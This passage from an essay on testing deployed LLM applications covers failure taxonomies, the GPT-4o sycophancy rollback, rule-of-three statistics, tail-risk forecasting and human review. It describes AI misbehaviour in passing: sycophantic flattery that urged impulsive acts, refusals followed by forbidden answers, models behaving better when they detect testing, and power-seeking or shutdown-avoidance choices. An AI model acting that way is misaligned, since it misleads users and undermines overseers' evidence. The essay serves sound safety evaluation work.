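| Factual errors and omissions | Mixing old and current workflows | Questions with answers approved by experts | Orchestration, system |
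| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | Commenting on a clinical matter | Requests that the assistant should refuse | Guardrail, system |
| Privacy and security | Repeating a person's identifier | Fake identifiers and hidden instructions planted in documents | All three |
| Bias | Giving large academic centres fuller guidance than small community sites | The same question with only the type of site changed | Orchestration, system |
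| Instability | Weaker refusals after a change of model | A fixed set of tests, compared with earlier results | Orchestration, system |
| Adversarial misuse | Speculating about the software's inner workings after a jailbreak | Red teaming, with successful attacks added to the fixed set | All three |

Suppose a study requires a patient's second visit between day 25 and day 31, but the assistant tells a coordinator that day 35 is acceptable. A program can detect the error by checking the answer for the correct dates, but the developer has to know what caused it to fix it. If the search returned an old version of the study plan, the fault is in the orchestration layer. If the assistant produced the correct range but the screen cut it off, the fault is in the system layer. Testing only the final answer would not show which layer is at fault.

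Zhou recommends extensive tests for guidance that affects clinical work and lighter ones for features that only rephrase documentation, which sensibly matches effort to stakes. He also suggests that a small change to the instructions may need only part of the test set. That seems less safe, because restoring a few lines of instructions was enough to make Grok praise Hitler. Once the fixed set is automated, running all of it after every change usually takes little time or money.

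Zhou also rates checks for refusal phrases as highly suitable for automation, but these checks would miss the cases Choi and colleagues found, where a response opens with a refusal and then gives the forbidden answer. Zhou publishes no test results for the assistant and acknowledges that nobody has yet evaluated the framework across several organisations. The framework is useful as a checklist of what to test and where, but there is no evidence yet that it reduces failures.

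### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had far more test data than most developers when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic: it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the chatbot also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

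The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

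Before release, OpenAI ran its standard test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. Its safety tests mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

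Experienced staff had also talked to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some felt its behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but it had not told these testers to look for it, and none of its release tests measured it. The company had to decide whether the testers' concerns outweighed the good results. It released the update because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

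OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal data had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Monitoring found the fault within days, but only after OpenAI had released the update to everyone.

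OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release checks. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test results looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes offer a version to volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

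A larger A/B test would probably not have prevented the mistake. Increasing the number of user comparisons between two versions from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces the margin of error on their preference from about three percentage points to about 0.3. OpenAI would have known more precisely how much users liked the update, but it would have learned little more about whether the model encouraged bad decisions. The A/B test also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were part of the training, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well on it.

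OpenAI could have checked for the fault directly with a much smaller test of 50 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair would have described the same risky plan, with the user enthusiastic in one and doubtful in the other. If the model praised the plan to the enthusiastic user and criticised it to the doubtful one, it was following the user's opinion. Specialists could have read all 100 answers in a day or two. This would have added more depth than another 99,000 user ratings, because it would have measured a failure that the existing tests did not.

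This test is easier to think of in hindsight. Expert testers must often have doubts that come to nothing, and a company that cancelled a release over each one would release very little. But OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few days instead of cancelling it or ignoring the testers. The delay would have done little harm because the previous version still worked. OpenAI could have used the time to ask the testers which answers had bothered them and to write more prompts like the ones that had produced those answers.

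## How many tests a safety claim needs

Suppose the developer of the nursing study aid runs 3,000 tests and finds no harmful answers. The failure rate might be zero, but it might also be 1 in 5,000, because an application with that failure rate has a 55% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. It almost certainly isn't 1 in 100. A clean result rules out high failure rates, and the more tests the developer runs, the lower the rates it can rule out.

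### The rule of three

Let p be the failure rate and n the number of tests. If each test passes or fails independently of the others, the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)^n, by the same reasoning as for repeated use. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which this chance is 5%:

**(1 − p)^n = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

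**p ≈ 3/n**

A developer whose n tests all pass can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because with a higher rate, n tests would turn up at least one failure more than 95% of the time. This rule of three works well for more than 30 tests.

Doctors have used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has done 60 such operations without a death can't rule out a death rate of almost 5%.

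For an application with 100,000 uses a day, the rule gives these limits:

| Tests, all passed | Failure rate is below about | Failures a day that the result still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | Up to 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Up to 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Up to 0.1, or one every ten days |

A developer whose product passes 3,000 tests without a failure may therefore still have a product that fails 100 times a day. To support a claim of at most one failure a day, the developer would need 300,000 clean tests. The law firm's summariser needs far fewer because it is used only 2,000 times a month. With 3,000 clean tests, the firm could claim at most about two failures a month.

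If some tests fail, the 3 in the rule rises to 4.7 for one failure, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. One failure in 3,000 tests gives a limit of about 1 in 630. The developer can't restore the old limit by fixing the fault and passing the same 3,000 tests again, because the fix was designed to pass them. Running new batches until one has no failures doesn't restore it either. An application that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 5% chance of passing any one batch of 3,000, but a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 batches.

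The limit also applies only to the tests as a whole. The email writer described earlier had 19,200 test cases, 20 for each of 960 combinations of task, user group, language and harm. If all of them passed, and the mix matched real use, the overall failure rate would be below about 1 in 6,400. But for any single combination, 20 passing tests rule out only failure rates above 14%.

### How the stakes affect the number

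The 95% standard is a convention, and a developer can choose a stricter one when a mistake would do more harm. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows how to do this by comparing the possibility that the application fails at an unacceptable rate with the possibility that it fails half as often. A clean result is more likely under the lower rate, so it reduces the odds that the rate is unacceptable. The next table shows how many clean tests it takes to reduce those odds by different amounts, with the 95% standard for comparison.

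| What the clean result should achieve | Unacceptable rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds | 138 tests | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Rule out the rate with 95% confidence | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Suppose the two possibilities seem equally likely before testing, and releasing an unsafe product would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The developer should then reduce the odds that the product is unsafe to 1 to 100, which takes 9,204 clean tests if the unacceptable rate is 1 in 1,000. If releasing an unsafe product would be only ten times as bad, 4,602 tests are enough. Going from ten to 100 times as bad therefore doubles the number of tests, while making the unacceptable rate ten times lower multiplies it by ten. Higher stakes usually mean both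 that the mistake would be worse and that the unacceptable rate should be lower.

Most public benchmarks are too small for the right-hand columns. The largest of the eight that Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts, and AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520. A model that gives harmful answers to 1 in 1,000 prompts like these would pass all 520 about 59% of the time. At 1 in 10,000, it would pass 95% of the time, so passing would be almost no evidence that the true rate is lower.

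Showing that an update has improved an application takes even more tests. A developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. A few hundred prompts are therefore weak evidence that an update has halved the failure rate, unless the original rate was much higher than 1%.

Testing becomes impractical when the failure rate to be ruled out is very low. If the unacceptable rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 independent tests without a failure can't halve the odds that the application has that rate. Kaur chose 100,000 tests as an example, and a program that looks for keywords could check more answers. But if specialists have to read the answers, few developers could afford even 10,000 tests.

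### A limit is not an estimate

The 3/n limit is a poor number to put into the formula for expected harm. Suppose one tool has passed 300 tests and another has passed 3,000. If we used the limits as their failure rates, the first would seem ten times as dangerous, although neither has failed a test. Drug regulators have a similar problem when they use the rule of three for side effects that nobody had during a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make some of these side effects look more common than they are.

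*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such limits can backfire in later decisions and recommends estimating the rate from all available information. For a developer, that could include failure rates of earlier versions or similar products. The developer of the law-firm tool could then calculate the expected harm from both the best estimate and the limit. If both results are acceptable, more tests probably won't change the decision.

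### When the rule of three fails

The rule assumes that the tests are independent, that the scorer notices every failure, and that the test inputs resemble real ones. In practice, all three assumptions are usually at least slightly wrong.

Near-duplicate prompts are the easiest problem to overlook because they make a test set look large. If a study aid gives the right adult dose of paracetamol, it will probably also give the right dose when the question says "acetaminophen". The usual correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each prompt and ρ is the correlation between their results. This correlation is 0 if the versions fail independently and 1 if they always pass or fail together.

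GovTech's 33,600 test prompts, for example, consist of 21 versions of each of 1,600 basic prompts. If every prompt had passed, the limit would have depended heavily on ρ.

| Correlation (ρ) | Effective number of tests | Failure rate is below about |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33,600 | 1 in 11,200 |
| 0.1 | 11,200 | 1 in 3,700 |
| 0.5 | 3,055 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,600 | 1 in 530 |

This correction is only approximate. The developer can't estimate ρ from a run with no failures, because all the results are the same, so they have to take it from earlier tests that included some failures or assume a high value.

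Red teams can make the same mistake when they count messages. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a chatbot 100 messages, choosing each one based on the last reply, has run one test, not 100. By the rule of three, 50 such tests without a success show only that such a test succeeds less than about 6% of the time.

A skilled attempt can still provide far more evidence than a benchmark prompt. Suppose a red team would break a weak application 90% of the time and a sound one 10% of the time. If the team fails once, the odds that the application is weak fall to a ninth of what they were. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. But a failed attempt is much weaker evidence if the red team breaks sound applications almost as often as weak ones. The developer can measure how often the team breaks weak applications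 by having it attack a version with known weaknesses. Kaur says that laboratories often build such versions but almost never report how often their tests break them.

If the scorer misses some failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is higher. For example, if it catches only half of the harmful answers, 3,000 tests with no detected failures rule out failure rates above 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000. In general, the limit after n such tests is 3/n divided by the share of failures the scorer catches. The rule of three also applies to testing the scorer itself. If it catches all of 60 answers known to be harmful, it probably misses fewer than 5% of similar failures.

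Missed failures are rarely spread evenly across types of task. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), which tested models that carry out tasks with software tools, scored their behaviour with both a language model and fixed rules. The two seldom disagreed, but when they did, the language model had judged a task safe although the rules had detected a harmful change, such as a leaked document. This happened most often in tasks involving security or passwords. An average catch rate of 95% would be misleading if most of the missed failures were leaks.

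The last assumption, that test inputs resemble real ones, is the hardest to check. In the earlier nursing aid example, 0.05% of questions were about real patients. If the developer tests 3,000 questions chosen at random from real use, it can expect only one or two of these. The aid could give a harmful answer to every question about a real patient and still have a 22% chance of passing all 3,000 tests.

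Testing these questions separately requires far fewer tests. If the developer writes 3,000 realistic questions about patients and the aid passes them all, its failure rate on such questions is below about 1 in 1,000. Since these questions make up only 0.05% of use, harmful answers to them make up less than about 1 in 2 million of all answers. Random testing would need 6 million tests without a failure to reach the same limit. The calculation depends on knowing how common these questions are and on writing test questions that resemble the ones nurses ask.

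Public test sets often differ greatly from ordinary use. Kaur compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. The difference is partly deliberate, because the benchmarks imitate people seeking harmful information. The comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks, but it does mean that a clean AdvBench result can't support a claim about how often ordinary users will get a harmful answer.

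### One answer per prompt

Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They gave five small open models 313 plainly harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any tricks to get around refusals. Each model answered every request once, always choosing the most likely next word, and then 10,000 times with the normal randomness. Another model judged the answers.

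| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer, not the share of answers that were harmful. For many of these requests, only a few answers in 10,000 may have been harmful. The ranking of models can also change with the number of tries. With few answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but after 1,000 answers per request, it gave harmful answers to more.

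The judge's mistakes matter more with so many answers. If it wrongly flagged 1 safe answer in 10,000, 63% of requests that received only safe answers would appear to have produced a harmful one. Such mistakes probably explain only a small part of the result for Llama-3.1-8B. Even if every flag on Olmo-3-7B's answers was a mistake, and the judge made as many mistakes on Llama's, most of the 74% would remain.

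Asking each test question once can be a good design when a developer wants to know how often real users will get a harmful answer. If the developer can collect 3,000 answers, testing 3,000 different real questions once each is better than testing 300 questions ten times each, because answers to the same question are correlated. The application has to run with its normal settings, including the randomness. But one good answer doesn't show that a particular question is safe. If a wrong answer could kill someone, as with a question about a child's overdose, the developer should ask that question hundreds or thousands of times.

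Testing each request more than once also matters when attackers can try again. Suppose 1% of harmful requests succeed on the first try. If every request has a 1% chance, 63% of them will succeed at least once in 100 tries. If instead 1% of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, the figure will still be 1% after 100 tries. A test with one answer per request can't distinguish between these cases. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore makes a few attempts at each request and estimates how the chance of success varies between requests to predict the success rate for many more attempts.

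Users also phrase the same question differently. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the tested models. Rewording often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the chance rose from an estimated 1 in a million to about 1 in 5 with the most dangerous wording. A developer who asks one version of a question 10,000 times may therefore miss the problem.

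### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of computing. Importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the chance of rare events, needs fewer. The tester draws answers from a comparison model that gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for the difference by weighting each harmful answer. The weight is the real model's probability of producing that answer divided by the comparison model's.

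For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 answers from the comparison model are harmful, and the real model is 500 times less likely to produce each of them. Each one counts as 1/500 of a harmful answer. Together they add up to 0.1 harmful answers in 1,000, so the real model's failure rate is about 1 in 10,000. If the tester had drawn the 1,000 answers from the real model, they would have had a 90% chance of seeing no failures.

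Angell and colleagues found that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match ordinary sampling. They could estimate a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method helped most with rarer failures, where developers need it. It also worked for invented facts and sycophancy, though they tested it on only 20 questions for each.

The researchers could check the method only against failure rates that ordinary sampling could measure, and they left out requests for which 10,000 answers produced no failure. Estimates far below 1 in 10,000, including the 1 in a million for Phi-4, are therefore less certain. The method also requires access to the model's internal parameters, so a developer who rents a model from OpenAI or Google can't use it, although those companies could run it themselves and publish the results.

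### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Even with a precise failure rate for every question in a test set, the developer doesn't know about the questions that aren't in it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, proposed a way to predict how dangerous the worst question will be among many more than the developer has tested. It has five steps:

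1. Estimate the probability of failure, p, for each query in the test set. The tester can ask the query many times or, if the failure is one specific sentence, calculate its probability directly from the model.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores. In a set of 1,000 queries, the highest score represents a query that is about 1 in 1,000, and the tenth highest one that is about 1 in 100.
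4. Plot these scores against the logarithm of how rare the queries are, and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to rarer queries, such as 1 in 100,000, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. For many kinds of data, the highest values follow a simple pattern even when the rest do not, and with this score the pattern is a straight line.

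Here is an invented example in which the line fits perfectly.

| Rarity of the query | Chance that one answer to it is harmful | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 (10^−8) | Test set |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (10^−4) | Test set |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 (10^−2) | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 (10^−1) | Forecast |

The exponent halves at each step, from 8 to 4 to 2 to 1, which gives a straight line on the score scale. If the developer had asked each of the 1,000 test queries once, every answer would almost certainly have been safe. But a set of 100,000 queries will probably include one that produces a harmful answer about a tenth of the time.

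Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both (the models before safety training). They used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 queries for each. They based each forecast on 100 to 1,000 queries and compared it with the actual worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

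The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. This rose to 86% for forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries based on 900. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe product.

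However, some forecasts were very far off. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the others must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000. A developer could use such a forecast to decide which risks to investigate, but shouldn't rely on it alone to approve a release.

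Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other harmful wordings. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword anywhere in each answer. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would fail more than half the time. Jones and colleagues also tried the method on 100,000 system prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to predict whether any would lead the model to choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts were again more accurate than the simpler method's, although the model answered only multiple-choice questions.

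In all of these experiments, the test queries and the later queries came from the same source, and the later set was at most 1,000 times larger. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the forecast on real ChatGPT users' messages that a dataset had marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested, which came from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families. For the smallest Qwen3 model, it was too low by a factor of about 63 in an example chosen to illustrate a large error.

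An offensive first word is a much milder failure than instructions for a weapon, but the result is still a serious problem for the method, because developers need it to work on real messages. One likely reason is that real messages are more varied than those a model writes from a single set of instructions. If the most dangerous kind of message is too rare to appear in the test set, the line describes only the less dangerous kinds. Schwarzer and Niekum showed this with a game in which users try to extract a password from a model. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the messages. A test set of 44 messages has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a later set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one.

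The researchers propose training the model so that its highest scores follow the line. In the password game, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic messages, their first attempts ruined the models, which then mostly replied with asterisks. A gentler version that barely changed the model reduced the error by a factor of about three. The idea is promising for companies that train models, but the researchers have tried it only on models with at most 8 billion parameters, and a developer who rents a model usually can't retrain it this way.

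Angell and colleagues improved the first step of the forecast by using importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer, not just one exact sentence. Using 30% of their reworded requests, they accurately predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. Both groups came from the same set of rewordings, so the result does not address the problem that Schwarzer and Niekum found.

### What more tests can't fix

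More tests can't reveal a harm that the scorer doesn't check for, such as the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update. They also can't make up for a missing kind of input. If every test gives the child's weight in kilograms, even 3 million clean results provide no evidence about what happens when a nurse enters it in pounds.

A clean result also applies only to the version the developer tested. After a change to the instructions or the model, rerunning an automated test set is cheap, but having specialists read 3,000 answers again costs almost as much as the first time. Before paying for a large expert review, a developer may therefore want to ask the provider how long the model version will remain available.

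Some models may detect that they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would. In that case, running more tests adds little evidence, because the same change in behaviour affects all the answers. Making the tests look like real use, for example by mixing test questions into ordinary traffic, would help more.

These tests measure only what the application writes. If a summary leaves out the renewal clause, the client loses money only if the lawyer also misses the omission. Testing another 3,000 summaries would give a better estimate of how often the tool makes this error, but would not show how often lawyers catch it.

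## How expert review before action lowers risk

Review raises the catch rate, so fewer harmful outputs lead to harm, but it does not change what the model writes. If the law-firm tool writes 20 harmful summaries in a month and lawyers stop 16 of them, four can still lead to harm.

The protection therefore lasts only as long as the lawyers keep reviewing. If they get busy and forward summaries unread, all 20 reach clients, and the expected harm is five times as high. Testing only the reviewed summaries would not reveal this risk, so it makes sense to test the tool's output before review as well. The lawyers' corrections improve the tool itself only if the developer uses them, for example to rewrite its instructions.

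### Review and other human checks

Unlike a spot check, expert review covers every output before anyone acts on it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports a pilot in which 31 physicians used AI to help write 7,545 clinic notes and assessed 356 of them, or 4.7%, for errors and possible harm. Reviewing a random sample of that size helps estimate how often notes are wrong, but by itself it would stop fewer than one error in 20.

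Monitoring after release usually finds a problem only after people have acted on the outputs. A complaints channel has the same limitation, and it also depends on someone recognising the error and reporting it. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends giving users an easy way to report problems and having a person monitor the reports, but lists this separately from human review of outputs before use.

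A user's own judgement can amount to expert review if the user is qualified and checks the output. For example, a lawyer can review a contract summary by comparing it with the contract. A parent who asks a chatbot for a dose of medicine usually can't review the answer, because a parent who knew enough to check it would have had little need to ask.

### What the argument for review assumes

Review should stop most harmful outputs if five premises are true:

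1. The reviewer sees every output.
2. The reviewer has the knowledge and information to recognise an error.
3. The reviewer has time to look for errors.
4. The reviewer has the power to stop or correct an output.
5. The reviewer judges the output independently of the draft.

One weak step in review can limit the share of harmful outputs stopped, even if the other steps work well. Suppose reviewers see 90% of harmful outputs, recognise 80% of those they see, and stop 95% of those they recognise. They then stop 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 68%, of all harmful outputs.

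To make sure reviewers see every output, the software has to hold each one until someone approves it. People skip some checking if they can. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, 56 health professionals who regularly used generative AI for documents estimated that they checked 70.3% of its outputs line by line. If they found 90% of the errors in those outputs and none in the rest, they would catch about 63% of all errors.

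The hold for review also has to cover everything the application says. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a Google system that interviews patients and then drafts a medical note and a message for a doctor to review. The system was not supposed to give personal medical advice during the interview, but it did so in about six of 60 test consultations, and the patients read that advice before a doctor could review it.

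OpenAI advises that reviewers should know the system's limitations and have access to any information they need to verify an output. For example, it says that people reviewing summaries of notes should be able to consult the original notes easily. Knowing the limitations tells reviewers which errors to look for. The developer of a tool that reviews contracts for a law firm could tell lawyers, for instance, that the tool misses renewal clauses most often when they are in an appendix.

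Reviewers need access to the source most for catching omissions, because a summary doesn't show what it left out. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, makes the same point about missing facts in clinical notes. In Google's system, doctors could see the full interview beside the note and the draft message. A law firm could display the contract beside the summary, link each statement to its clause and list the clauses the summary omits.

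Reviewers who have the right information also need enough experience to use it. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, had six physicians in Seoul edit AI drafts of discharge notes. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the physicians removed the invented treatment, but the least experienced one left it in. We can't conclude much about experience in general from one error, but it shows that a qualified reviewer can miss an invented treatment.

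How long a check takes depends on the output. Three minutes may be enough for a short letter but not for the summary of a 60-page contract. The developer should measure how long a careful check takes, arrange enough reviewers for the busiest day, and let outputs wait if reviewers fall behind. A chatbot that must reply within seconds can't wait for a reviewer. Google's system partly avoids this problem by interviewing the patient immediately and leaving the diagnosis and treatment plan for a doctor to approve later.

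Reviewers also need a practical alternative to approving a bad output. In Google's system, they could edit the note and the message, then either sign off or ask for a follow-up consultation. A doctor may approve a doubtful message if the only alternative is to leave the patient without an answer. Even when the software offers better options, an employer can undermine them by setting a quota of approvals per hour.

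The last premise, independence, is the hardest to secure because of automation bias. Song and colleagues compared the physicians' edited notes with the AI drafts and with notes the same physicians had written themselves for the same cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, the edited notes' overlap in wording was 0.83 with the AI drafts and 0.69 with the physicians' own notes. Staying close to the drafts is not necessarily bad, since they were good and rewriting a good sentence wastes time, but an error is more likely to survive when the reviewer starts from the draft.

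For outputs where a mistake could do the most harm, the developer can ask reviewers to reach their own answer first. A nurse could enter the dose she has calculated before the software shows its own, and a second person could look into any difference. This takes longer, so it suits a short calculation better than a long document.

Clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi also leave the first judgement to the clinician. Their AI tool flags possible errors in the clinician's decisions and records, and the clinician decides what to do about them. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Arora and Singhal (2025) report that independent physicians who rated the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool than among those without it. Because the AI checks the expert here, the result is not evidence that experts catch errors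 in AI drafts, but it does suggest that a developer worried about independence should consider this arrangement.

### Evidence that review improves outputs

A study has to compare AI outputs before and after review to find out what reviewers contribute. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't shows only whether the tool is useful to its users.

*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital that compared edited AI drafts with unedited drafts and with documents written without AI. Seventeen doctors produced discharge summaries and referral letters for six simulated eye patients, eight by editing AI drafts and nine without AI. Eye specialists then scored these documents and the unedited drafts without knowing which were which. Song and colleagues ran a similar study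 in Seoul with 50 emergency cases. Higher scores are better in both studies.

| Study and measure | AI draft before review | AI draft after review | Written without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto, discharge summaries (out of 10) | 6.0 | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| Kyoto, referral letters (out of 10) | 5.3 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Seoul, completeness (out of 5) | 4.34 | 4.23 | 4.03 |
| Seoul, correctness (out of 5) | 4.45 | 4.38 | 4.20 |
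| Seoul, conciseness (out of 5) | 3.98 | 4.23 | 4.11 |
| Seoul, clinical usefulness (out of 5) | 4.16 | 4.17 | 3.85 |

Review improved the Kyoto drafts a great deal. In Seoul, review mainly shortened the drafts, and the reviewed notes scored slightly lower on completeness and correctness. That decline may not be real, because it was no longer statistically significant when Song and colleagues counted only each evaluator's first rating of each case. The most likely reason for the difference between the hospitals is the quality of the drafts. The Kyoto tool used a small general model to fill in templates, while the Seoul researchers had trained their model on hundreds of the hospital's own cases.

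The Kyoto scores may overstate the gain in safety. The unedited drafts scored about as well on potential for harm as the documents doctors wrote without AI, so much of their weakness was in other areas. The trial was small, and a single specialist scored all the documents for each case.

Vedadi and colleagues found even less benefit from editing. In their 60 scenarios with actors as patients, doctors' edits improved the AI's diagnoses in about four and worsened them in about 13. The same doctors also reviewed notes by less experienced physicians, without knowing who had written them, and improved the diagnoses in about 12 of 60. Review seems to help most when the draft is poor. The formula for expected harm has no term for errors that reviewers introduce, so a developer should subtract these from the benefit of review.

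According to *For the record*, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. However, a misheard word often makes the sentence look odd, so it is easier to spot than a fluent false statement from a language model.

Evidence from law and customer service shows that people can work well with AI drafts, but it does not show how many errors people remove from them. *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports a randomised trial in which upper-level law students completed six legal tasks using an AI tool that searches legal sources, OpenAI's o1-preview model, or no AI. Both AI tools significantly improved the quality of the work.

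*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which Alibaba gave a randomly chosen half of 5,940 new customer service agents AI suggestions that they could send, edit or ignore. Access to the suggestions cut the time agents took to identify a customer's problem by 7.9% and raised average ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. But customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Among the agents who had previously had the best ratings, using the suggestions led to lower ratings and more repeat contacts. A developer who judged this kind of supervision by customer satisfaction alone would conclude that the answers had improved, even though there was no sign that they solved more problems.

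None of these studies measured the share of dangerous errors that reviewers caught across a large set of outputs. Edit counts don't measure it either, because people edit for many reasons. Nurses at three Taiwanese hospitals revised between 51% and 86% of AI-drafted handover notes, depending on the hospital, shift and month, according to *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*. A note counts as revised even if the nurse tidied the layout and missed a wrong dose. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found corrections to names, drug doses and test details, but also paragraphs that clinicians had only turned into lists.

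### The cost in reviewers' time

Suppose an application produces 1,000 outputs a day and each takes three minutes to review. Review then takes 50 hours a day. If a reviewer can do this carefully for six hours a day, the developer needs nine reviewers, before allowing for weekends and holidays. At $100 an hour, review costs $5,000 a day, or $5 per output. Three minutes may also be too little. *For the record* covers simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that rate, review would take 75 hours a day.

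Whether review is worth this cost depends on how many outputs are harmful. If 1 in 100 is harmful and reviewers catch 80% of them, they stop eight a day at a cost of $625 each. If better instructions and filters have reduced the rate to 1 in 10,000, the same reviewers stop one about every 12 days, at $62,500 each. With an average harm of $5,000, as in the law-firm example, review is well worth its cost at the higher rate but not at the lower one. For an output that could kill someone, it may be worth the cost at both rates.

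Expert review is impractical for an application with a large audience and low stakes. Even at ten seconds per poem, checking the haiku generator's million poems a month would take about 2,800 hours and prevent at most $500 of harm.

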